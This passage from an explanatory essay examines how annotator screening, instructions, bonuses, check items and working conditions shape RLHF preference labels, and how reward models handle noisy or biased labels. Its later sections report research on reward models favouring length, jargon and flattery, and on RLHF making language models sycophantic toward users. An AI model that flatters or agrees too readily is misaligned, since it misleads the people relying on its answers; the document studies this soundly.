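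The 74% accuracy overstates how predictable people would be in a harder test. Each set of 13 included two easy questions, in which one lottery was clearly better, and an AI model could get these right without knowing anything about the person. Most of the new lotteries were slight variations on the old ones, and the experiment lasted 27 minutes on average. However, 74% may be close to the highest possible accuracy. If a person picks one option 75% of the time at random, even a perfect model of her would be right only 75% of the time.

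### What prediction leaves open

A successful prediction of this kind shows that something affecting a person's choices stayed the same across both sets. It could be a settled preference or a feature of the task, as when a developer correctly predicts that Carla will pick the first reply.

Predicting later labels from earlier ones also doesn't show that a preference existed before the first question. The business students who started from an arbitrary number priced later goods consistently with earlier ones, so their first prices would have predicted the rest well. And if Hornsby and Love are right that choosing an option shifts a person's taste towards it, early labels would predict later ones partly because the early choices helped to cause the later ones.

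Predicting a person's answers across methods is a harder test than predicting them within one method. Lichtenstein and Slovic's student kept choosing the safer gamble but pricing the riskier one higher. His answers were perfectly predictable within each method, but anyone who used his choices to predict which gamble he would price higher would have been wrong every time. If an annotator has a settled preference, her choices in October should predict the scores she gives new replies in December, even when the questions are worded differently.

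Evidence about where preferences come from has to predate the labelling. Chen and colleagues have a little, because participants stated their priorities before they saw any replies, and those priorities were related to which models they favoured. So something that influenced the scores already existed before the conversations started. But participants had filled in the survey shortly beforehand, and someone who has just told researchers that creativity matters to her may look for it in the next reply she reads.

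## What paid labelling does to the recorded preference

An annotator usually judges replies to a stranger's message, following written instructions, for someone who checks her answers and can stop giving her work. Each stage of this job can affect the recorded preferences by making annotators more careful, changing who gives the labels, or making one answer pay better than another. Extra care makes labels less random, but changing who labels or which answer pays better can shift the totals in one direction even when everyone reads carefully.

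### Hiring people who agree with the researchers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT. It found them through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a supplier of labelled data. They were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and three quarters of the 19 who answered a demographic survey were under 35. Such recruitment determines who labels the data but doesn't change those people's attention or answers.

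Candidates then took a screening test. They flagged sensitive text and ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts and said for which topics or cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech. The researchers made the final choice subjectively. Such tests are common, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes developers keeping only the labellers who agree closely with experts.

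An agreement test measures carefulness and shared taste together. Suppose one candidate reads carefully but likes shorter answers than the researchers do, and so disagrees with them on 30% of pairs. She scores 70% and narrowly misses the cutoff. Another candidate clicks at random on a fifth of the pairs and agrees with the researchers on 85% of the rest. He scores 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 50%, or 78%, and gets the job.

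Screening can therefore change the totals without changing anyone's preferences. Suppose 60 of 100 candidates prefer warm replies, 40 prefer blunt ones, and the researchers prefer warmth. If the screening test removes 10 candidates from the first group and 30 from the second, the share who prefer warmth rises from 60% to 83%, and the fitted score gap rises from 0.41 to 1.61.

OpenAI's results suggest that its own screening had a much smaller effect. OpenAI hired a second group of labellers from the same companies without testing them, and they also clearly preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3. They agreed with each other 77% of the time, slightly more than the 73% for the screened group. OpenAI also divided the screened labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted 72.4% of the labels from people in their training groups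 and 69.6% of those from the group left out. Neither result shows that the people OpenAI rejected would have given the same labels on close comparisons, because all five groups had passed the same test and the choice between InstructGPT and GPT-3 was often easy.

### Instructions that settle the answer

OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain. One response gives a quick method with a slight risk of burns, and the other gives a safe method that may not work. A conscientious labeller might choose the quick method under the first instructions and the safe one under the second. This wouldn't show that she lacks a settled preference, because OpenAI had asked her two different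 questions. But a developer who merged the two sets of labels would be averaging over different instructions as well as different people.

The instructions for the final evaluations also allowed exceptions. Labellers could favour a much more helpful response if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject wasn't something like medicine, law or loan applications. For borderline cases, they were told to ask themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant, so their own preferences could again affect the label, but only where the rules hadn't settled the case.

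Instructions to labellers can affect how the finished model answers. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several factors. OpenAI had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, and its researchers suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging as a result. If they are right, the model hedged because labellers followed their instructions, whether or not they liked such answers themselves.

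OpenAI also stopped asking labellers whether a response was potentially harmful, because answering required too much guesswork about how people would use it. The company replaced this with narrower questions, such as whether the text contained violence or insulted a protected group. Those questions leave labellers less room to make up a view on the spot, but they also cover less of what people mean by harm.

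OpenAI's researchers say the model follows their own preferences as well as the labellers', since they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers also influenced the model by supplying most of the prompts. The researchers add that the labellers' preferences depended partly on the instructions, on who gave them and on being paid. They call for more research on how instructions and screen design affect labels.

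Later practice seems to involve more instruction. In Lambert's description, a developer and a data company first agree on a long document of priorities and unusual cases. The data then arrives in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a contract of about $500,000. The first weeks are partly for adjusting the goals and methods, and developers expect to discard more of the early data than of the later data. Most of the labels they keep therefore come from people who have had time to learn what the client wants. If those people's answers have become more alike by then, they may have discovered similar preferences, as Plott would predict, or they may have received the same corrections.

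### Clear rules and bonuses where an answer is right

Image labelling shows how instructions and bonuses can affect people's answers when the task has a right answer. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) asked 307 people to judge whether building entrances in 100 photographs were free of barriers for wheelchair users. One group had a single broad standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without help. Another had detailed rules about steps, kerbs and ramps, and a third had an incomplete version of those rules.

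People with the full rules were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the incomplete rules and 74.9% for the broad standard. Half the participants could earn a £3 bonus on top of £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly drawn answers were right. Those offered the bonus averaged 80.1% correct, and the others 78.2%. The bonus made a significant difference only among people who had the full rules.

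The bonus slowed people down, from 2.47 to 3.14 seconds per image, and may have made them more careful. It helped most when the rules were complete, probably because extra time is little use to someone who doesn't know what the researchers count as a barrier.

Even here, the instructions partly determined which answers counted as right. One of the researchers had labelled the photographs using the detailed rules, under which a ramp without a handrail counts as a barrier. A participant who had only the broad standard could be marked wrong for sensibly deciding that a wheelchair could get up such a ramp. Some of the 11-point advantage of clear rules must therefore come from knowing the researchers' definition rather than from better judgment about wheelchairs. This problem is worse in preference labelling, where the developer's definition is often the only standard for a right answer.

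### When the bonus depends on matching

Suppose that an annotator prefers response A, but thinks there is a 70% chance that the developer's answer key says B. She earns a bonus of 0.5 if her label matches the key. Her expected bonus is then

Reporting A: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

Reporting B: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

Reporting B is worth 0.2 more. If she thinks the key's answer is B with probability q, the advantage of reporting B is the bonus times (2q − 1). This is zero at q = 0.5 and negative below that, so a false report raises her expected bonus only when she thinks the key is more likely to disagree with her than agree. She may still report A if her dislike of giving a false answer outweighs the 0.2 gain.

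The temptation to match the majority mainly affects annotators who think they are in the minority. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer B and 40 prefer A, but half of the 40 label B anyway, there will be 80 labels for B and 20 for A. The fitted score gap in favour of B rises from 0.41 to 1.39. The labels then overstate how much the annotators agree, even though nobody was careless or changed her preference.

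Pay can also depend on other workers' answers. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011), Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen tested social and financial incentives on online workers who analyzed the content of a website. Workers were more accurate when they had a financial reason to think about how others would answer. Most of the other incentives had little effect. The researchers could mark the answers as right or wrong, so a worker who tried to predict what careful colleagues would say would often reach the correct answer. If she were asked which of two poems she preferred, the same method would lead her to the popular choice, whether or not she preferred it.

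Payment based on other people's answers doesn't have to favour the majority, however. Drazen Prelec proposed a method called the Bayesian truth serum, which was among the incentives that Shaw and colleagues tried. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. Part of the payment depends on

ln(actual share giving the answer / share that people predicted)

If 40% choose A when people had predicted only 25%, those who chose A score ln(0.40 / 0.25), or 0.47. Those who chose B score ln(0.60 / 0.75), or −0.22, even though most people chose B. People who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than others do, so each expects her own answer to be the one that others underestimate. Prelec proved that, under certain assumptions, answering honestly then gives the highest expected score if everyone else is honest. Workers have to take this largely on trust,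 since few could check the formula while doing the job. The formula also rewards only an honest report of the opinion they have when they answer, which they may have formed a moment earlier.

None of this shows what payment itself does to preference labels. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to judge the same AI responses with or without pay. Comparing paid annotators with visitors to a public site such as Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, wouldn't isolate the effect of payment, because visitors also choose to come, write their own prompts and have no supervisor. A proper trial would recruit volunteers before mentioning money, then randomly assign them to receive nothing, a fixed payment, or a bonus for matching an answer key. The bonus group is needed because a fixed payment may affect only effort, while a bonus also gives people a reason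 to choose the answer they expect to be in the key.

### Check items chosen by a reward model

Developers often hide items with known answers, called golden questions, among the ordinary work. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that these items should have very certain answers and look like the rest of the work, so that annotators can't work hard only on the checks. They find candidates by giving pairs of responses to a reward model. If the model gives a probability p that people prefer the first response, its certainty about the pair is 2 × |0.5 − p|, which is 0 when p is 0.5 and approaches 1 as p approaches 0 or 1.

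They tested the idea on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person compared nine pairs of responses, mostly to dangerous or unkind requests, to choose the safer one in each pair. Two of the pairs were checks, on which a reward model's confidence exceeded 99.99%. The checks looked like ordinary items to 45 people, while the other 45 saw an extra sentence in each check telling them which response to select. Everyone received a base payment of 1 and could earn another 0.5 by getting both checks right. The table shows how often people chose the expected answer on the remaining seven pairs.

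| Type of check | People who passed both | People who failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking item | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Item with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

People who failed either kind of check did worse on the other items, and the ordinary-looking checks seemed better at identifying them. Failing an ordinary-looking check went with a score about three quarters of an item lower, compared with half an item for the other kind. But the test had only seven items, so the gap between these differences could be due to chance. If individual scores typically vary by one item, and a quarter of each group failed a check, chance alone would move that gap by about seven percentage points, which is more than the observed gap of about four.

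Liu and colleagues also suggest that ordinary-looking checks have a stronger influence on how people behave. Their experiment can't show this, because everyone was offered the same bonus and faced checks, so there was no comparison group that labelled without checks. The results measure how well a check identifies careless people, but not whether it makes anyone less careless.

This design also gave annotators little incentive to answer dishonestly. In the earlier example, an annotator who can't tell which items are checks, and who expects to get the other check right nine times in ten, gains 0.04 (0.2 × 2/9 × 0.9) by reporting B instead of A. With so little to gain, many people would probably say what they thought.

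### Clear items and contested items

The seven ordinary pairs in the experiment also had fairly clear answers, because the researchers used only pairs where a reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 90%. In one pair, a user wanted to bully a classmate online without getting caught. One response discouraged him and the other explained how. Whatever her values, a labeller who picks the explanation as the safer response has almost certainly stopped reading.

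A model's certainty may not mean that people are certain too. One of the two check items was a request for a cheap way to harvest endangered species without legal attention. One response recommended licensed contractors, mentioned legal repercussions and suggested planting programmes. The other said that there was no efficient and legal way to do it. Most people would probably call the second safer, but a careful reader might hesitate. Liu and colleagues compared a reward model with human labels in six datasets. In most of them, the two agreed more than 90% of the time on the most certain tenth of the items, which is good agreement but well short of 99.99%. Liu and colleagues say that human experts could make the final selection.

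Now suppose that a developer runs out of clear items and starts using pairs on which the reward model is only 75% certain. It requires eight matches out of ten, the pass mark that Laux and colleagues used. The chances of passing are then as follows:

| Annotator | Chance of matching each check | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, with typical tastes | 75% | 53% |
| Careful, with unusual tastes | 40% | 1% |
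| Clicks at random | 50% | 5% |
| Always gives the answer a model would give | 100% | 100% |

When an existing model determines the expected answers to golden questions, the only reliable way for an annotator to pass is to predict what that model favours. A careful annotator with unusual tastes does worse than one who clicks at random. If the model has learned to favour long or confident answers, annotators who aren't swayed by length or confidence will fail, and the labels for the next model will come disproportionately from those who are. Golden questions can thus improve attention when the items are clear, but on unclear items they can select for agreement with an earlier model.

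More checks don't necessarily produce more effort either. If the pass mark is 80%, a worker who wants the bonus needs to aim well above it when there are ten checks, in case she is unlucky, but only just above it when there are a thousand. Liu and colleagues show mathematically that, because workers respond this way, adding checks improves monitoring much more slowly than ordinary statistics would suggest.

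### Comparing annotators with themselves

In a second article, *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that people may legitimately prefer different responses, so comparing an annotator with an expert is a poor test of her care. They propose checking whether she agrees with herself. In their model, an annotator either gives an item her full attention or chooses at random, and the developer wants to know how often she does each.

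Suppose that a careful annotator agrees with the expert on 70% of items and repeats her own choice 95% of the time. If she starts flipping coins on a fifth of the items, her agreement with the expert falls only to 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50%, or 66%. Her agreement with herself falls much further, because both answers must be careful for the 95% to apply:

0.8² × 95% + (1 − 0.8²) × 50% = 79%

The developer would need more than 500 expert-labelled items to make the drop twice the size of typical chance variation, but only about 25 repeats. Using repeats also avoids penalising her for having different tastes from the expert.

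Repeats have other weaknesses. Carla's habit of picking the first reply will look like care if the order stays fixed, while Ben will look careless although he means every answer. And if consistency earns a bonus, an annotator has a reason to adopt a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer response. The developer would then be paying her to construct a preference and keep to it. Repeats can show how stable people's judgments are, but a developer who wants to know this should avoid paying for a particular result.

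### The cost of losing the job

A bonus of 0.5 is small compared with the value of the job. If the rest of a contract is worth 2,000 to an annotator, and each failed check raises her chance of removal by one percentage point, a failed check costs her 20 on average, or 40 times the bonus. Someone who wouldn't give a false answer for the bonus might give one to keep her income. OpenAI kept its team small so that its researchers could stay in close contact with full-time labellers. That must have helped the labellers understand the task, but it also gave them more income to lose.

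Removing labellers changes the recorded preferences even if the threat of removal doesn't change how anyone labels. When a developer drops people for disagreeing with experts, each review of the team repeats the effect of the initial screening. OpenAI saved money by having only one contractor label most comparisons, so most had no second opinion to show what a departing labeller would have contributed. Removing people who fail checks with clear answers is much easier to defend, since those failures are weak evidence of their taste.

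### Judging outside one's knowledge

OpenAI told its labellers to skip items that required expertise they lacked, although some used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they didn't speak. Contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, rated responses from Google's Gemini models. Until December 2024, their guidelines also told them to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise such as coding or mathematics, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relied on reporting by TechCrunch.

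The new guidelines read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or if the prompt contained harmful content that required a special consent form. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives a specialised cardiology question as an example of what a contractor without a scientific background could previously decline. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the item to someone better.

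A Google spokesperson defended the new wording, saying contractors could still give useful feedback on matters such as formatting and the change needn't make Gemini less accurate. The company also said the ratings don't directly affect its algorithms, but in aggregate help it measure how well its systems work. If so, the episode isn't evidence about the labels used to train Gemini. But ratings can still mislead a developer that uses them to decide which version of a model works better.

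How much harm the rule does depends largely on what happens to the notes. Suppose that two responses to a cardiology question differ, and the less accurate one is better written. Three in ten raters know the subject, and 90% of them choose the accurate response. The others can judge only the writing, and 70% of them choose the better-written response. The accurate response then gets

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 30% = 48%

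and narrowly loses. If raters who don't know the subject can skip it, the accurate response gets 90%. Google could recover that result from the notes by separating the two groups of raters, and it would learn something about the writing as well. If only the ratings reach the final record, a sensible judgment about style becomes a false one about medicine.

Skipping is an imperfect filter, because some people overestimate their knowledge and some experts underestimate theirs. A "don't know" option in a survey has the same drawback, but offering it to Bishop's respondents still removed most opinions about a law that didn't exist. A rule against skipping filters out fewer people and gets more labels, some of which record non-attitudes or a preference about something other than the question.

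### Asking a chatbot for the answer

An annotator who doesn't know the answer, or who wants to finish sooner, can ask an AI system. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and a program that detects AI text, they estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a later study with other colleagues, they found that about 30% had, and that asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to copy and paste cut this roughly in half.

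These figures come from small writing jobs in 2023. A chatbot saves more work on writing a summary than on choosing between two responses, so the share of preference annotators who use one could be lower. But their use would be harder to detect, because a click has no writing style to recognise. Chatbots have also become much better at judging text since then, so annotators have more reason to trust their answers.

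Golden questions are unlikely to catch annotators who pass on a chatbot's answers. Liu and colleagues chose questions whose answers a reward model was almost certain of, and a chatbot would probably choose the same answers, so an annotator who relies on one looks like one of the best on the team. Repeating items doesn't help much either, since a chatbot often gives the same answer twice. When these checks fail, the developer pays human wages for AI feedback that it could have bought directly and labelled as AI feedback.

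Annotators' use of AI can be acceptable if the developer wants accurate answers. An annotator who uses a chatbot to look up a drug interaction and checks the source it gives before choosing has improved her judgment. But if she asks it which of two condolence messages is kinder and copies the reply, the label doesn't record her own preference.

### Guessing what the client wants

Annotators have to guess what other people want, even when everyone acts in good faith. OpenAI asked its labellers to infer what the user had meant, but they saw only the prompt, not the setting in which someone would read the answer. They also had to work out how the researchers wanted them to handle cases the instructions didn't cover.

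For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang spent several weeks at two companies that label images for computer vision. They concluded that annotators' own views had less influence on the labels than the priorities of managers and clients, who set the categories. Annotators of AI responses may have more room for their own judgment, but they can have just as much reason to consider what the client would say. In accounts summarised in Feedbagel's *Human Contract Workers Describe Grueling Conditions Training Google's AI Systems*, raters describe tight deadlines, low pay and little information about the purpose of their work. These accounts show why a rater might give the kind of answer that had been acceptable before, though not how often anyone changed an answer.

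People who answer surveys seem much less eager to please than this might suggest. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019), Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson repeated five political science experiments online with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them, chosen at random, what the researchers expected to find. This didn't change the results. Even offering participants money to answer as the researchers expected didn't consistently move the results in that direction.

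This is strong evidence against the idea that people bend their answers whenever they can guess what a researcher hopes for. It also gives us less reason to expect a faint hint about the client's taste to change many labels. But Mummolo and Peterson's participants answered a short survey once. They didn't receive corrections over several weeks or risk losing their jobs, and to confirm a hypothesis they often had to work out how people who had read a different version would answer. An annotator's task is much simpler if her instructions say that accuracy comes before warmth. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that a few practice rounds with corrections changed people's choices, and participants in the fairness experiments behaved differently when they merely believed they were training an AI.

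Following such instructions isn't necessarily a distortion, and some researchers think annotators should apply the developer's standard. The problem arises when a developer asks for annotators' own preferences but pays for agreement. The developer could find out how often this matters by asking annotators, on a sample of items, both which response they prefer and which they think the client wants. Only the second answer should count towards their bonus. If the two answers rarely differ, the problem is minor.

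### Distress as a possible source of bias

Working conditions might also change what annotators really prefer while they work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people under sustained strain may come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval before slowly moving on to advice. The strain could come from distressing prompts in the labelling itself, or from earlier work such as reviewing violent material. If strain has this effect, the labels would record constructed preferences, shaped in part by the annotator's own state.

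Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it, and say they have no direct evidence of it in RLHF. The reports of psychological strain are mainly about content moderators and safety labellers. They don't show how many of these workers also compare AI responses, or whether strain changes their choices when they do.

If a share f of labels comes from people under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting response by d, the overall rate rises by f × d. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with hypothetical values of f = 20% and d = 15 percentage points. The rate then rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%, and the fitted score gap goes from 0 to 0.12. Like errors caused by wording or layout, this shift wouldn't cancel out if the developer collected more labels under the same conditions.

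They also consider annotators who share an office, a manager and a stream of upsetting material, and whose judgments may therefore move together. Suppose that 1,000 people work in groups of 200, and that the correlation between judgments within a group is 0.1. The labels then contain about as much independent information as labels from

1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) = 48

separate people. This doesn't make the average shift any larger. It means that the developer knows much less precisely what the average is than the number of annotators suggests.

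Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions, the most direct being that annotators' preference for comforting responses grows as they see more distressing material. Testing it requires records of what each annotator saw and when, which only developers and data companies have. Outsiders can test other predictions on finished models, such as the prediction that replies to people in distress will be unusually reassuring but replies to neutral questions will not. The pair contrast this pattern with a model that has become equally warm on every subject. But a developer who told annotators to reward kindness towards distressed users would get the same pattern from annotators who were under no strain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that deliberate design could explain such differences between models, and without data on the annotators it seems a likelier explanation than strain.

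An experiment inside a data company could separate the explanations. Annotators who already do both kinds of work would spend some mornings on distressing material and others on neutral material, in random order. Each afternoon they would compare the same kinds of replies to anxious users, under the same instructions. If they chose the more comforting reply more often after the distressing mornings, their state would be affecting their labels. If there were no difference, the company would not need to limit the distressing work to correct its preference data, though it would still have other good reasons to limit it.

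## What reward models and AI judges do with unstable labels

A reward model learns from many thousands of labels, so one wrong label hardly matters. Random errors mostly cancel out, leaving the reward model with a weaker version of the right ranking. But errors that all push the same way can reverse the ranking, and collecting more labels won't fix that.

### Random flips and a steady pull

Suppose that annotators choose warm reply A over blunt reply B 75% of the time, and that a software fault then flips 20% of the labels at random. The recorded share for A is

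0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65%

The fitted score gap falls from 1.10 to ln(0.65 / 0.35), or 0.62, but A still scores higher. If P is the true rate and ε is the share of labels flipped, then

recorded rate − 50% = (1 − 2ε) × (P − 50%)

so the order survives as long as the fault flips fewer than half the labels. A developer can make up for the lost precision by collecting about 2.8 times as many labels (1 / 0.6²).

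Random flips still do some harm, because they shrink large gaps more than small ones. If 99% of annotators reject a dangerous reply, the gap is 4.60, about four times the gap for warmth. At the same 20% flip rate, it falls to 1.35, only about twice the reduced gap for warmth. A language model trained on these scores could give up too much safety for a little more warmth.

Suppose that annotators who read carefully prefer a short reply to a long one 60% of the time, but on a third of the comparisons they hurry and pick the longer reply. The short reply then wins two thirds of 60%, or 40%, of the comparisons, and the reward gap goes from 0.41 in its favour to 0.41 against it. If the hurried annotators had chosen at random, the short reply would still have won 57% of the time. With 100 labels, chance typically moves the 40% by about five points, so the developer might doubt the result. With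 10,000 labels, it moves the figure by half a point, and the developer would be almost certain that annotators prefer the long reply.

Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, make a similar point about language models that agree with users too readily. In their mathematical analysis, a bias in annotators' preferences can make the trained language model more agreeable even when the reward model has unlimited data. They attribute the problem to the preferences themselves rather than to a failure to model them.

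### Small pulls in the labels, larger ones in the scores

The preference for longer responses in real labels can be small. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. But a reward model can rely on a feature like length more heavily than people do.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked at 2,500 examples from the data used to train several popular reward models. When only one of two responses used a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers then had an AI model rewrite responses to add length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and compared the reward models' choices with the majority choice of three people. On average, the added features correlated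 at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, but this ignores the opposite signs, which mean that the models tended to favour features people slightly disliked.

The rewritten responses were often extreme. One said that exercise "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis", which someone who likes the occasional technical term could easily dislike. The results suggest that the reward models extended a mild preference for jargon well beyond the cases in which people held it. They don't show that the original annotators were wrong about jargon.

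A preference for longer answers is sometimes justified. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that users sometimes ask for detail and that a thorough explanation is usually longer than a vague one. Developers who remove the whole effect can therefore overcorrect. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues gave five reward models a choice between right and wrong answers to school maths questions, varying the length of the right answer. An older reward model did much better when the right answer was wordy. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage wordiness, did worse when it was wordy and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can push training towards another.

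### Flipping the labels on purpose

Wu, whose experiment with swapped responses found that people usually accepted a false record of their choice, also tested how false labels affect reward models. He used about 161,000 training pairs from Anthropic's preference data and flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random. He trained two kinds of reward model on them, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), and tested both on 8,552 pairs whose labels he had not changed.

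His main measure was the reward margin, the average difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. He estimated that the margin would halve with 16.3% of the labels flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the reward model agreed with the label, changed much less at low flip rates. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points at 10% flips, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%, where it was no better than chance.

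Much of this follows from the arithmetic of randomly flipping labels. If annotators choose the better response 90% of the time, the margin should halve when about 19% of labels are flipped, and if they barely prefer it, when 25% are. Wu's two estimates fall on either side of that range. We'd expect a halved margin and nearly the same accuracy from a reward model that still ranks responses in the right order but with less confidence. The language model would then change less during training, because developers limit how far it may move to gain a given amount of reward, but they could partly compensate by relaxing the limit.

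After Wu flipped 10% of the labels, DeBERTa reversed its ranking of 11% of the test pairs, which is better evidence of damage than the 0.9-point fall in accuracy. Accuracy fell so little because most of the reversals cancelled out. About 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. But the flips probably don't account for all of the 11%, because two reward models trained on identical labels from different random starting points would also disagree on some close pairs.

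He also found that scores became more closely related to length as he flipped more labels. Even the reward model trained on 50% flips ranked responses partly by length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Its labels contained no information, so they couldn't have taught it to prefer long responses. The pattern must come from the reward model or the way he trained it, which means annotators aren't always the source of a link between length and scores.

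*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar resilience. Its reward model scored 0.804 on a standard benchmark when a quarter of its training labels were random, 0.757 when half were, and 0.532 when all were. This is less impressive than it looks, because a random label is right about half the time, so making half the labels random is roughly equivalent to flipping a quarter of them.

### Close pairs and the best of 64

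Wu next flipped 30% of the labels, either on the pairs with the largest margins, which he calls easy, or on those with the smallest, which he calls hard. Flipping the hard pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while flipping the easy ones left it largely intact. DeBERTa reversed its ranking of 40% of the test pairs when the hard pairs were flipped and 23% when the easy ones were.

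If this result holds up, it is bad news for developers, because people are most likely to construct a preference when a comparison is close. But in Bradley–Terry training, a false label moves the scores nearly twice as far on a pair with a predicted preference of 95% as on an even pair, so one would expect flipping the easy pairs to do more damage. Wu doesn't state whose margins he used to sort the pairs, which makes the result hard to explain. He also flipped every hard pair, whereas annotators with no settled view would contradict their earlier choices on only some of them.

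In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) give further evidence that the pattern of errors matters. They flipped labels according to features of each pair, such as response length, and trained a small language model on the labels using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. When they flipped 10% of the labels in UltraFeedback, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 61.8%, a drop of 6.4 points compared with Wu's 0.9. The data, training method and model all differed from Wu's, so the comparison is only suggestive.

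Wu also checked whether worse reward models lead to worse responses. For each of 200 prompts, he had a language model write 64 responses. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest (best-of-N selection), and a reward model trained on the unflipped labels then graded that response. Selection raised the grade by 0.335 over a random response when no labels were flipped, but by almost nothing when 50% were.

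Every reward model, including the useless one, gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation. The warning is a good one, but scores would rise this way even if they were random, since the highest of 64 random numbers is nearly always higher than the first. A rising score is therefore not evidence of better responses. The grades may also be biased, because they came from a reward model trained on the original labels. If those labels favoured length, the grades did too.

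Wu chose how many labels to flip, so these results don't measure how many real labels are constructed, or even how many are wrong. He suggests that real data may approach the damaging flip rates, because his participants often disagreed with the existing labels. But people with different settled preferences also disagree. Random flips imitate Carla's random clicks reasonably well, but they imitate Ben's answers poorly because he has no truer answers to restore.

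### Correcting for noise

Statisticians can reasonably reply that they know how to deal with errors like these. The simplest correction assumes that a known share ε of labels are flipped. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the version for DPO, in which the corrected loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

((1 − ε) × loss for the label − ε × loss for the opposite label) / (1 − 2ε)

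With ε = 0.2, each label for A counts as 1.33 labels for A and minus 0.33 for B, and vice versa. With 65 recorded labels for A and 35 for B, the corrected count for A is 65 × 1.33 − 35 × 0.33, or 75, the true figure from the first example. At ε = 0.5 the labels contain no information, so the formula divides by zero.

The correction works only if the errors are random and the developer knows how many there are. Ana's labels contain no flips, yet the correction would raise her 75 labels for warmth to 92. In the example with hurried annotators, the short reply got 40% when it should have got 60%. The correction would lower that to 33%, making the wrong result look more decisive.

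Xu and colleagues let ε vary from pair to pair and estimate it from the length of the responses, how predictable their wording is and how far apart their scores are. With 40% flips added to UltraFeedback, the method reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO. But they had generated the flips with the same kind of formula that the method fits, which made this a favourable test. Without added flips, the method raised accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but the trained model's responses won about as often as before (66.9% compared with 67.0%).

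Their method can represent annotators who make more mistakes on long responses, but not annotators who favour the longer response, because it uses the size of the length difference and ignores which response is longer. They also assume that annotators first label according to their true intention and that something then corrupts the label, but if a preference is constructed, there may be no earlier intention to recover.

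Another approach is to drop suspicious labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, train a reward model that can leave out labels that conflict with those on similar texts. To show the scale of the problem, they ran error-finding software on five datasets. It flagged 39% of the labels in Anthropic's data and 3.6% in another human-labelled set, HelpSteer. The software flags labels that seem unlikely, so it will probably miss a bias that similar examples share. An unlikely label may come from a careless annotator or from one with unusual tastes, so dropping such labels can change whose views count, much as filtering the PluriHarms annotators changed which prompts counted as harmful.

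### Modelling the annotator and the question

Richer models describe the people as well as the responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, review several. A common one gives each annotator a reliability β:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r_A − r_B)))

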